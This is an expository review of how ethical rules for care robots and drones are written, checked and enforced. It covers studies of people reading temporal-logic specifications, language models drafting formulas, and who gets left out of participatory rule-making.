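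Part of this may come from how the faults were counted. The repair table has four fewer faults for the self-driving car than the main results, and one fewer for the dressing robot. Those two cases have four situational conflicts and one, respectively, so the table may omit them. It also marks one fault as too complex, and leaving that out would give 62.

Kolyakov and colleagues don't explain their lower figure or break it down. They may have left out the conflicts and redundancies, since the 38 unprevented dangers and 2 cases of excessive restriction add up to 40. Leaving out conflicts would be odd in a paper that spends much of its space on them, and the match may be a coincidence. Their list of participants also differs, with a doctor in place of one of the engineers. The figure of 68 is the easiest to defend because readers can add it up case by case.

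### Comparing two versions of the tool

Users of the first version complained that they had to guess what was wrong when they misspelled an event or forgot to define it. They also complained that fault reports listed the value of every measure at every moment, although only a few mattered. Kolyakov and colleagues added an editor that completes names and points out errors, and they removed irrelevant measures from the reports. When the rules fail to prevent a danger, the new report also lists rules that mention the same events.

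They then asked four people to understand and resolve one conflict and one unprevented danger with each version. They don't give a unit for the times, which are probably in minutes.

| Participant | Conflict, old version | Conflict, new version | Danger, old version | Danger, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.27 | 2.49 | 6.46 | 2.45 |
| Doctor | 1.50 | 1.15 | 3.30 | 1.29 |
| Software engineer | 3.51 | 2.42 | 5.82 | 2.69 |
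| Philosopher | 3.39 | 2.36 | 4.26 | 3.10 |
| Average | 3.67 | 2.11 | 4.96 | 2.38 |

Everyone was faster with the new version on both tasks, which is encouraging. But each person worked on different cases with the two versions, so the cases may explain some of the difference. Differences between people were also as large as any effect of the tool. The doctor solved the ALMI conflict in 1.50 with the old version, while the engineer and the philosopher took 2.42 and 2.36 with the new one.

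It is also unclear who started with the old version. According to the text, the engineer and the philosopher did, but the labels in the results suggest that the psychologist and the doctor did. The new version also changed both the reports and the editor, and Kolyakov and colleagues attribute part of the time saved to automatic completion. They timed the repairs but don't report whether anyone judged their quality. A fast repair could be a poor one, such as deleting a rule that causes a conflict.

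The list of related rules helped when it had three entries, as in the health monitoring case. When it had nine, as in the forest case, using it was hardly better than reading the whole set of rules.

### Enforcing rules while a robot is running

Once a set of rules has no conflicts, a robot still needs software to apply them. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to monitor the robot's situation, work out which rules apply and send the robot the required actions. The rules are separate from the rest of the robot's program, so a team can change them without rebuilding the program.

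The team's example is a robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, with nine rules about training, meals and personal data. They ran 750 test cases with random conditions, and the software chose the expected action every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average, a negligible delay for a robot that greets people and counts exercises. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below 300 milliseconds for sets of about 300 clauses.

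The team concludes that the software is effective at enforcing ethical principles. The tests support a narrower claim, that it follows the rules as the team interprets them, because the expected answers came from the same interpretation. One of the training rules shows why this matters. In simplified form:

1. If the patient isn't exercising, show the next exercise after a minute,
2. unless they did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them,
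3. unless they have already had encouragement, in which case ask what they want to do,
4. unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session and alert the nurse.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' version, the robot reaches each "unless" only if all the earlier conditions are true. In the language used for ALMI, the last true condition decides, whether or not the earlier ones hold. For a patient with a physical problem, the two readings have these results:

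| What happened in the session | De Sanctis and colleagues' reading | Reading in the ALMI language |
|---|---|---|
| The patient did every repetition | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| The patient did too few and hasn't had encouragement | Encourage the patient | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| The patient did too few and has had encouragement | Suspend and alert the nurse | Suspend and alert the nurse |

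De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid interrupting patients who merely lack motivation, and they expect other software to deal with severe problems. But a nurse who read the English rule would probably expect the results in the last column. The disputed word is "unless", which hardly anyone would think to put in a glossary.

Some choices appear only in the code. One rule has the robot ask to keep the door open if the room is "too warm". The program defines this as 26 degrees or more, but the comment beside it reads "above 26". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which would allow a room to be too warm to some degree.

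The team also interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. The interviews covered a clause that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One academic thought the clause reflected a legal requirement and didn't promote autonomy, while two thought it protected autonomy. The team followed the first view and removed autonomy from the principles listed for the clause. The robot behaves the same either way, but someone who later searched for rules that protect autonomy wouldn't find this one.

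The team has tried only the training rule on a real humanoid robot. The prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it couldn't enforce the one-minute rest in that rule or run ALMI's fall and smoke rules, which depend on deadlines.

### When two rules share a name

The fall and smoke alarm rules may not conflict, because `CallEmergencySupport` presumably means the fire service in the smoke rule but could mean an ambulance or a carer in the fall rule. A woman who refuses an ambulance after a fall hasn't told the robot not to call the fire service if there is smoke.

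Feng and colleagues translate each event name into a single class of events, so every use of `CallEmergencySupport` refers to the same kind of call. If the people who wrote the rules meant two different services, the team should use two names, such as `CallFireService` and `CallMedicalHelp`. The conflict then disappears, and the team doesn't need to shorten the ban on calling to one minute. If one call centre handles everything, the conflict is real. The software can't distinguish these two cases because the written rules are the same in both.

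The opposite mistake is to treat two words for the same action as different, which hides conflicts. In the rehabilitation centre, the robot "informs" the nurse if a patient is in a phase of sleep when the robot shouldn't wake them, and "alerts" the nurse if the patient is at risk of low blood sugar. The two words may indicate different urgency, or they may mean the same thing. Suppose the centre adds a rule against alerting nurses while they hand over to the next shift. If the words mean the same thing, the rule should block both messages, but a checker would apply it only to "alerts" and miss the conflict with the rule about sleep.

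The newer editor can catch a misspelled name, but not a correctly spelled name with two meanings. Calinescu and colleagues recognise that the professions lack a common language, and recommend teaching engineers about norms and other professionals about AI. This would probably help with proxies and infeasible rules, but an experienced lawyer and an experienced engineer could still both write `CallEmergencySupport` and mean different services. An easier precaution is to write a sentence beside each event name describing what happens in the world, and have everyone who uses the name in a rule read it. For `CallEmergencySupport`, the team could start by asking each rule's author who is supposed to come.

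## Whether stakeholders can check a formal specification, and whether language models help

After the lawyer and the nurse agree on what `CallEmergencySupport` means, they still have to check the rule that uses it. The care robot's rules look like English, but engineers write many other robot specifications in temporal logic, a family of notations for stating what must happen over time. They often describe these specifications as human-readable.

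### Two formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "now or at some later point", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) can also attach time limits. A simple version of the care robot's fall rule would be

$$G\,(\text{fall}\Rightarrow F_{[0,4]}\,\text{call})$$

In English, the formula means that whenever the user falls, the robot calls for help within four minutes. Without the G, the formula would apply only to the first moment, and the robot would not be required to call for help if the user fell later.

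A village might want a rule about the spraying drone:

$$(\neg\,\text{spray})\;U\;\text{permission}$$

In LTL, "until" requires the village to give permission at some point, which the obvious reading, "the drone doesn't spray until the village gives permission", leaves out. If the village refuses for ever, the formula is false even if the drone never sprays. A weaker operator, W, lets the drone wait for ever, but most people would read both versions aloud in the same words.

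### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a specification written in signal temporal logic allows. Their 62 participants came from a pool of public volunteers at MIT and from formal methods research groups, whose members work with such logics. After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60.

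Each case showed a map for a simple version of capture the flag and a specification that limited how the blue team could move. To win, the blue team had to bring a flag home without meeting a red player, and the red players stood still. Participants chose among three answers: every permitted plan wins, no plan can meet the specification, or some permitted plan loses. They earned more for each correct answer.

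Participants got 13.6 out of 30 right on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but approving every specification would give about 50%, because half of them were valid.

Participants approved specifications more often than they rejected them, even when the specifications allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Approving a faulty safety rule is worse than rejecting a good one, because the faulty rule goes into the robot, whereas the rejected one is looked at again.

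The specifications came in three formats: the raw formula, English text with every symbol translated and each condition on its own line, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the formats. A study of this size could miss a small benefit, but unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty, since the English version had none. Readers of all three formats had to imagine every plan the specification allowed.

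Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, with a rank correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so in their right and wrong answers. The others were slightly more confident in their right answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. A team therefore can't use an expert's doubts to decide which formulas need a second reader.

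Siu and colleagues also searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed people can interpret such specifications. Three of these cited social science in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. A single search can't cover the whole field. They also discuss a few human studies from elsewhere, but all the participants had some training.

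### Asking people to show their work

The same laboratory then tried to teach the skill. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), 55 adults each judged ten specifications in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. One group simply answered, while the other two first had to draw robot routes that the specification allowed: three winning routes to call it valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

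| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although the people who drew routes spent about twice as long on the task. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, and the analysis left out eight people who had given up, so this result is not clearly better than 45%.

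The routes participants drew show where they went wrong. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. But when a specification was faulty, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed it. Presumably these participants had found three winning routes without looking for a losing one. One participant took a more promising approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, would do better.

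A single session may be too short for this kind of teaching to work. The game was also easier than real validation in one respect, because everybody knew what counted as winning, while the village would have to work that out too.

### What trained readers get wrong

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) studied people who had already learned LTL. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither he nor the audience, who had some knowledge of it, noticed. Over two years, the team surveyed students from a university applied logic course and researchers who mostly worked in formal methods. The table gives the share of wrong translations in the three later surveys.

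| | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| From English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them. The most common writing mistake was leaving out an "always", as in the fall rule without its G. When reading, many people forgot that "until" requires the second thing to happen. Half of the 2021 students made this mistake, as did 9 of the 11 students in 2022 and two of the researchers. Anyone who made it could have approved the drone formula while believing that the village was free to refuse.

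English keywords also caused misunderstandings. The 2021 students used a version of LTL that wrote the X operator as `after`, and some misread it because of the word's everyday meaning. The team renamed it `next_state` the following year, and its data suggest that this helped.

### Whether English-like rules are easier

Developers of SLEEC, the language used for the care robot's rules, are more optimistic. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* describes the language as accessible to psychologists, philosophers, lawyers, ethicists and regulators. Their claim is compatible with the experiments because the tasks were different. The SLEEC participants wrote short rules, often alongside technical colleagues, and used software to find conflicts, while Siu's participants had to find them in their heads. A lawyer may well be able to write and discuss a SLEEC rule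 without being able to predict everything that thirty rules together permit.

SLEEC's English wording is not enough to let stakeholders check a specification. For example, "unless" meant something different in the rehabilitation robot's software than it does in the care robot's rules.

Feedback from the tools may matter more than the wording of the specification. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair a set of SLEEC rules with four deliberate faults. With only the checker's report of each conflict, a list of events and clock ticks, each group repaired two of the faults. When a language model explained the conflict in plain language and suggested repairs, each group repaired all four, and one group did so in half the time. The rules were in the same English-like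 language both times. Kolyakov and colleagues also found that repairs were faster with clearer fault reports.

Only two groups took part, though, and both worked with the language model first and then without it on a different set of rules, so tiredness may have affected the results. The reported 63% drop seems to be in attempts per repaired fault, since the total fell only from 14 to 10. "Repaired" meant only that the checker found no more conflicts, and the model could suggest removing a rule as a repair.

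### Language models as interviewers and drafters

Language models could also help earlier, before there are any rules to repair. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a model that helps people find out what they want during a conversation. In a study with 75 online participants working on creative tasks, most people refined what they had asked for, and only four conversations contained a real reversal of preference. The true number of reversals could be higher, because people checked only the conversations that a language model had flagged as possible reversals.

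Some apparent reversals were users moving between options that the model had offered them. This is harmless when someone is choosing a direction for a story, but in an interview about values, a farmer who has to choose between "higher yields" and "safer spraying" may never mention his other concerns, such as his ducks. Each participant also had only their own wishes to satisfy, so the study doesn't show how a model would deal with an engineer and an ecologist who mean different things by "harm".

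The 2024 SLEEC work uses a language model more narrowly, to suggest how the terms in a set of rules are related. A checker treats every name as independent, so it would not detect a conflict between a rule that mutes notifications when the battery is low and one that sends the user a warning at that moment. The developers ask the model about pairs of names, for example whether two events can happen at once or always happen in a certain order. The model must give its reason before its answer. A program then removes answers that contradict one another, and stakeholders judge the rest.

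This might catch the possible overlap between "inform" and "alert" in the rehabilitation centre, but the model tended to identify too many relations, and its confidence scores were too arbitrary to use. Removing contradictions also leaves mistakes that are consistent with the rest of the specification. For a hospital triage robot, the model suggested that "meeting a user" and "meeting a patient" are the same event, and stakeholders accepted this on the grounds that only patients use the robot. But if a parent answered the robot's questions for a small child, the user would not be the patient.

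In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models draft temporal logic. They used 218 real requirements for systems such as a medical ventilator, an aircraft autopilot and robots in the nuclear industry. In their method, ARTEMIS, the model writes a sentence in a restricted form of English rather than a formula. The sentence has set places for when the rule applies, what triggers it and how soon the response must come, and it has exactly one translation into logic.

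The model wrote ten versions of each requirement, and the researchers counted a success if at least one matched a reading that experts found plausible. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best existing method. On 101 requirements that one rival method could not break down, ARTEMIS succeeded for 61% with Gemini and 27% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gemini produced no plausible version for about 14% of the 218 requirements, even when it could produce up to 1,000 versions.

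Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer outright mistakes. The study's finding about ambiguity should still hold, though. The researchers asked experts to list every reasonable reading of the requirements, and one ventilator requirement had as many as 64. Even a better model can't determine which of those readings the hospital had in mind.

### Reading a formula back

A stakeholder who can't read logic could ask a model to translate the formula into English and then check the translation. Suppose a resident says that the drone mustn't spray until the village gives permission. The model writes the formula with the operator U ("until") and translates it as "the drone does not spray until the village gives permission". She approves it because it matches what she said. But U also requires that permission eventually be given, so the rule she approved is broken if the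 village never gives it. The translation also leaves out that the formula imposes nothing after the first permission, so the drone may carry on spraying if the village changes its mind.

Greenman and colleagues had the same problem when testing students. A student who translates "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" has written acceptable English but may still misunderstand the formula, so the researchers added questions about particular sequences of lights.

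No experiment here directly tests a fluent back-translation by a language model. The closest is the English format in the capture-the-flag study, which brought no significant gain. That format translated the formula piece by piece, though, and a model could write something clearer. Hurley and colleagues deliberately left English out of their experiment. They cite older work by Rick Vinter and others, which found that people who read logical statements in ordinary language fall back on the shortcuts they use in conversation. More natural English might encourage these shortcuts.

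A model's description can also be incomplete. In *Beyond Source Code* (2026), models described programs in English so that a model could rewrite them in another programming language. In one case the description left out two things the new program needed, and a version corrected with the help of tests included both. Someone who read only the first description would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

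Having an expert read the formula as well is only a limited safeguard. Greenman's researchers still misread 15% of the formulas, and the experts in the capture-the-flag study were not much better than the novices. An expert who knows what U means may also not know that the village expects to be able to refuse. The resident knows this but can't tell whether the formula includes it. If the expert checks only the logic and the resident checks only the English, both can approve in good faith a rule that leaves out the ability to refuse.

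Proving that the drone obeys the formula won't reveal the mistake either. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines a related danger that arises when a language model writes a specification from both a requirement and a program that may be wrong. If the specification follows the program, the proof can succeed even when the program is wrong. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) lists misread questions and misunderstood constraints, as well as technical slips, among the errors in model-written specifications. *Specification Engineering*, a report on a seminar for researchers in software and formal methods, concludes that specifications from language models will need new validation methods.

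### Asking about scenarios

The team could show the resident some timelines and ask which are acceptable. The table compares the two versions of "until" with a third formula, G(spray ⇒ permission), which allows spraying only while permission is in force.

| What happens | Formula with U | Formula with W | G(spray ⇒ permission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The village never gives permission and the drone never sprays. | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
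| The village gives permission on Monday and withdraws it on Tuesday. The drone sprays on Wednesday. | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The drone sprays on Monday. The village gives permission on Tuesday. | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If she accepts the first timeline and rejects the second, only the third formula is left, and she has chosen it without reading any logic. Most people would think of the last timeline first, but it doesn't help her choose between the formulas because all three forbid it. So software should probably choose the timelines. Hurley's participants, who had to find their own examples, often found the ones that went well.

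ARTEMIS chooses them automatically. It looks for a timeline that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so that either answer removes about half of them. With n candidates, the number of questions is usually close to

$$k\approx\log_2 n$$

For 1,000 candidates, this is about ten. In Mendoza and colleagues' tests, no requirement needed more than 11 timelines, while an older method that compares candidates in pairs needed up to 93. ARTEMIS also breaks a requirement into parts, so the average timeline involved about three variables.

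The user in these tests was a program that answered according to an expert's formula without error, whereas real people would make mistakes. If someone judges each timeline correctly 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 11 in a row right is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, and a single wrong answer can eliminate the right formula. Asking some questions twice would help. The researchers also added expert-written formulas to ensure that the candidates included a plausible one. A team that relies on a language model alone for candidates may be choosing among formulas that are all wrong.

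*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses a quicker check for formulas drawn from driving codes. Software finds the shortest timeline that breaks the formula, and two of the researchers judge whether it also breaks the original driving rule. If it doesn't, the formula is wrong, but the researchers note that a formula that passes this check may still be wrong in some other way.

Luck can determine whether the team finds the fault in the drone formula with U. If any timeline the formula rejects counts as breaking it, the shortest such timelines are two that last one step. In one, the drone sprays without permission. In the other, it waits without permission and the timeline ends. NeuroSTAR picks at random between equally short timelines. If it picks the first, the resident would agree that the timeline breaks her rule, and the faulty formula would pass. She would object to the second, and the team would discover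 the problem.

Another approach is to get several translations from people or models that can't see one another's work, and compare them. If three translators each have an independent 20% chance of choosing the wrong reading, all three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But language models learn from similar text and may well make the same mistakes, in which case three matching translations are little better than one. A difference is more informative than a match, because software can turn it into a timeline to show the resident.

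The same applies to a model that translates a formula back into plain language. If the model is given the resident's original sentence, it may repeat her words instead of translating the formula, so the check is better when the model is given only the formula and the meanings of its terms.

Different stakeholders may also give different answers. A malaria officer might accept the second timeline, in which the drone sprays after the village has withdrawn permission, because stopping halfway through a treatment could leave mosquitoes breeding in half the fields. ARTEMIS selects one formula based on one person's answers, so the officer and the resident would get different formulas. The team would then know that the two disagree about whether the village can withdraw permission, which a better translation wouldn't resolve.

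## Who is left out when formalisation needs specialist skills

A resident can use timelines to gain some say over a formula she can't read, but only if the team invites her and the formula's symbols cover her concerns. A family that picks mushrooms in the wood could answer every question about permission and spraying without getting a chance to mention mushrooms. People can lose influence when a team chooses whom to invite, names the basic symbols, writes the rules, hears objections or makes revisions.

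### Who gets invited

Invitations to take part never reach everyone. According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), they typically miss the very worst off, people with low literacy, people without time and people outside the right networks. This happens whether or not anyone plans to formalise the results, as with the rice field workers who missed the meetings in Madagascar.

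Formal methods can further narrow the group of people consulted, because researchers who know the notation tend to work with colleagues. The largest group in Feng and colleagues' nine case studies was five people, who wrote rules for a robot that dresses elderly people, children and people with disabilities. None of the study's eight rule writers is listed as a patient or a care worker. The Barcelona formulas reflect discussions with three doctors and no patients.

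The forest drone is the clearest case of ecologists being left out. The University of Toronto's *ASPEN (Autonomous Systems for Forest Protection)* lists the four people who wrote the drone's rules: a safety analyst, a social psychologist, a specialist in moral psychology and law, and an engineer. None is an ecologist or forester. The checker found five dangers that their 15 rules didn't prevent, but an ecologist might have entered others for it to test, such as disturbing nesting birds.

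The wider project involved more people. The University of York's *Exploring AI’s capabilities to help manage the health of UK forests* (2024) lists a member of a Wildlife Trust, two researchers from Bangor University and someone from Defra, the British environment department, as working on governance. Beverley Townsend, a co-author of the SLEEC study, worked with them and may have brought some of their concerns into the rules. The university's examples, noise and intrusions on privacy, are about people who use the woods, although the project also planned to look at effects on wildlife.

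FORSAID, a European project on monitoring forest pests, set up a committee to address a similar gap. EU CAP Network's *Stakeholders’ involvement and needs* explains that most of the project's members were academics, so they began to recruit plant protection bodies, nurseries, forest owners and forest managers. These people know a lot about forests, but some of them also sell trees, so a committee like this may still need someone to represent forest life that isn't sold, such as fungi.

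In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) mention scholars who want designers to treat animals, plants and even microbes as stakeholders. These organisms can't take part themselves, so a person has to represent them, and two ecologists may disagree about whether to save a rare fungus or the trees around it.

### Whose terms become the symbols

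In the process that Calinescu and colleagues propose, the list of what the system can sense and do comes before the meetings at which a wider group writes rules. The group can ask for additions, but each addition has a price. The forest project planned to fit its drone with a tool that cuts branches for testing. Suppose an ecologist proposed this rule:

`when SampleRequest then CutBranch within 10 minutes unless nestPresent`

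Typing `nestPresent` takes a second, but an engineer then has to build something that recognises nests. A rule about low battery would take almost no extra work, because a drone already measures its battery. So concerns that match existing sensors get into the rules more easily than others. This puts care workers at a particular disadvantage. An experienced carer may notice that a woman isn't herself today and decide not to leave her alone, but no sensor detects what the carer noticed.

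The broad principles at the top also come mostly from specialists. Calinescu and colleagues start from documents such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (spring 2026), Nelson hopes that such principles will eventually reflect more than the discourse of experts and computer scientists. He suggests starting from public values, meaning goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses. In a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, over 80% supported privacy. A team could conclude from the survey that it should protect privacy, but not whether to define privacy as secrecy, control or contextual integrity. Nelson accepts that people disagree about particular cases, and wants them to have time to learn about a technology and discuss it before anyone records their views.

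A community can also supply the terms itself. Birhane and colleagues describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. Speech software learns from such annotations, so people who knew the language decided what the software would treat as correct. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, because they didn't want people with no connection to the language to shape its future. If outsiders had done the annotation, speakers could still have complained about the results, but the outsiders would have chosen the categories.

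### Who writes, contests and revises the rules

Whoever writes a rule makes small choices that the group never discussed. A patient who read the Barcelona group's variables might well have noticed that none recorded whether staff respected his wishes, since that would matter most to him.

Objecting to a finished rule is harder than helping to write it. Even trained readers often misjudge a formula, so a resident has little chance of finding a fault by reading one. She is more likely to discover it when the drone does something she dislikes, and then she needs someone to complain to. Under one policy on Nelson's list, people would be told when an automated process makes an important decision about them, and would have an easy and timely appeal to a human. A successful appeal would reverse that decision, but it wouldn't change the rule for the next person unless somebody also had the job of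 correcting it.

Calinescu and colleagues keep the care robot's guardrails separate from its core program, so a team can update them without fully retraining the robot. This makes mistakes easier to fix, but it also makes it easy to change a rule after the workshop participants have gone home. Suppose a care home found the robot slow and made it wait only five seconds for an answer after a fall, instead of thirty. A woman who speaks slowly would then count as unresponsive, and the robot could call for help that she was about to refuse. Care workers would probably notice first, but they may not have access to the rules, and residents who moved in after the workshop would never have discussed the rules with anyone.

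### Disbelief and missing terms

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. One kind is testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. The other is hermeneutical injustice, in which a society lacks the concepts someone needs to understand or explain an important experience, because people like them had little part in shaping those concepts. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed.

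To tell which problem a stakeholder has, a facilitator can ask whether a different speaker would have succeeded. Suppose a farmer warns that a spray is killing his fish, and an official dismisses the warning because farmers call everything poison. If the official takes the same warning seriously from an ecologist, the farmer has probably suffered a testimonial injustice, though this depends on whether the official was prejudiced or had good reason to trust the ecologist more on this point.

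Even if the ecologist spoke for the mushroom-picking families, none of the council's three figures (strikes, attacks and losses) would cover what they lose. This isn't quite hermeneutical injustice either, because the families understand their loss and can explain it in ordinary words, and only the specification lacks a term for it. The philosopher Kristie Dotson's idea of contributory injustice comes closer. It applies when people have adequate concepts of their own but others wilfully keep using a set that leaves those out. That would describe a team that heard about the mushrooms and kept its three figures anyway, whereas a team that never met the families made its mistake earlier, when it decided whom to invite.

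Some missing terms don't wrong any particular group. For example, the care robot's first vocabulary couldn't distinguish a user who refused help from one who was unconscious. The engineers couldn't express the difference either, and anyone can pass out after a fall. A gap looks more like an injustice if the missing terms are repeatedly ones that patients or residents would have asked for.

Someone has to approve the work of adding each new term, so the vocabulary can also have gaps because the person asking was not believed. If a carer asks for a measure of whether a resident seems confused, an engineer has to decide whether her observation justifies a week's work. If he would do it for a doctor but not for her, the missing measure will look like a technical limitation of the robot a year later. Published case studies mostly report the finished rules and their faults, so they don't show how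 often this happens. A team could find out by logging each proposed term, who proposed it, and why the group accepted or refused it.

### Criticisms of participation in AI

Inviting more people doesn't help if nobody acts on what they say. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation without giving participants real influence. They distinguish three things that people call participation:

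- **Work:** people label images, correct errors or simply use a product, and this improves the system, often without their consent or any payment.
- **Consultation:** designers ask people for their views during a short project.
- **Justice:** designers and communities, especially marginalised ones, form a long partnership and share control of the design.

Most elicitation methods in medicine and robotics are forms of consultation, including the two workshops for the lung disease app. Consultation can become a formality. Sloane and colleagues note that cities have begun to require workshops before they approve building projects, and that experts may hold these workshops without considering anyone's recommendations. If regulators required a community meeting for every safety specification, developers could treat the meetings the same way.

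Masakhane, an online community with more than 400 participants from over 20 countries, produced benchmarks for machine translation from English into 39 African languages. It set no entry requirements, and members could move between roles. But Birhane and colleagues are concerned that companies with more data and computing power could use the results in their own products and gain more from them than speakers of those languages do.

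The same paper argues that participation is no substitute for democratic government. A company can ignore the residents it invites to a workshop, or stop inviting them, whereas citizens have a right to hold their government to account. On this view, a drone company could ask residents what time of day to spray, but public law should decide whether drones may spray over people's homes at all.

Sloane and colleagues go further and say it appears impossible to design genuinely just machine learning products, given the economic system that produces them. The Māori project is a partial counterexample, because the community kept control of its data and insisted on building any technology itself. But the project wasn't a company's product, so it doesn't show that a company could do the same.

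Both papers argue from history and examples rather than measured outcomes. Birhane and colleagues explain that benefits such as a sense of empowerment are gradual and hard to quantify, so a cost-benefit analysis can make participation look wasteful. That is fair, but it is easy to count how many rules in a specification changed because a participant objected. The organisers of a workshop that changed no rules should be able to explain why.

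### Training, paid intermediaries and vetoes

One remedy is to teach engineers about norms and other professionals about AI, as Calinescu and colleagues recommend. Such training depends on universities and professional societies, so it would take years and mainly reach graduates. A patient with dementia or a farmer in the middle of the rice season won't take a course, and a short lesson in logic may not help them much, judging by the route-drawing experiment.

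Residents could instead have an intermediary who reads the formulas for them and brings back cases to judge. Birhane and colleagues point out that everyone in a participatory process carries an epistemic burden, the effort of learning enough to question and decide, and an intermediary takes over part of it. The residents also deserve payment. Sloane and colleagues want people whose labour improves a machine learning system to have a choice about it and be offered compensation, and the same reasoning applies to a farmer who spends two days in workshops.

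Adding one person to a group needn't take much time. Feng and colleagues estimate that developing, collecting and evaluating all nine of their case studies took about 140 hours, or roughly 16 hours per system. By that measure, an ecologist could have joined the forest drone group for about two working days. Repeating the process takes more work. A drone firm that expands from one village to fifty can copy its code almost for free, but it needs fifty sets of meetings. Sloane and colleagues say that companies have to set money aside for this as a product spreads.

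An intermediary also gains influence over the people they represent. The intermediary chooses which cases to bring back, and the residents can't easily check the choice. An intermediary paid by the developer may avoid cases that would delay the project. The village could choose the intermediary and have the developer pay through an independent body, though this adds administration.

Unlike the other remedies, a veto doesn't require anyone to read a formula. The developer has to explain the system well enough for people to agree to it. The Māori community used this kind of veto when it refused to share its recordings, and Masakhane also tried to give its members ways to veto decisions. Calinescu and colleagues come close to allowing a veto when they accept cancelling a project because stakeholders disagree about its requirements. However, they don't say how much disagreement is enough to cancel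 a project, and they list criteria for ending a negotiation as something researchers still have to develop.

Vetoes can hurt people who have no say in them. If one village refuses to have its marsh sprayed, mosquitoes that breed there may infect people in the next village. So it makes sense to limit a veto to matters that mainly affect the person or group holding it, such as a patient's own treatment or a community's own recordings. For everything else, people could have a right to record dissent beside the rule, with an example and a deadline for the developer to reply. This takes little effort and gives whoever revises the rule a specific objection to work from, but the developer can still reply without changing anything.

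### Letting the public set the limits

The public could also decide how much risk to accept, while specialists write the models and formulas that apply the decision. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, is supporting work on this approach as part of a £59m programme to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI. The call for proposals for this work, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered a total of £3.4m to between two and six teams for up to 18 months.

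ARIA asked for tools that would let representative groups deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risks. It also asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which show how often accidents of different sizes may happen. If F(N) is the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, a limit often has this form:

$$F(N)\le\frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}$$

C sets how often accidents may happen, and α sets how much stricter the limit becomes for large ones. For the two readings of the engineer's estimate for 1,000 flights, we assume that C is 0.01 and that anyone struck by a drone dies.

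| What could happen | Frequency | Limit if α = 1 | Limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone kills one person | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| A drone kills 100 people at a fête | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The expected number of deaths is the same in both rows. With α = 1, both risks are just acceptable. With α = 2, the risk of a disaster at the fête is a hundred times too high. Dividing the work makes sense for this kind of question, because residents who know no logic can discuss whether one disaster is worse than a hundred separate deaths, and a specialist can turn their answer into a value for α.

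But N counts only deaths, so the curve leaves out the asthma attacks and the fungi. ARIA is interested in adapting such curves for AI, and a team could measure something other than deaths. Whoever chooses that measure decides what counts as an accident before the public sets any limit. Specialists also estimate the frequencies. If residents think the true risk to one person is 1 in 10, they can demand a stricter limit, but they really need someone independent to check the model. The public would therefore have to help choose what the model measures, and the specialists would have to defend their estimates.

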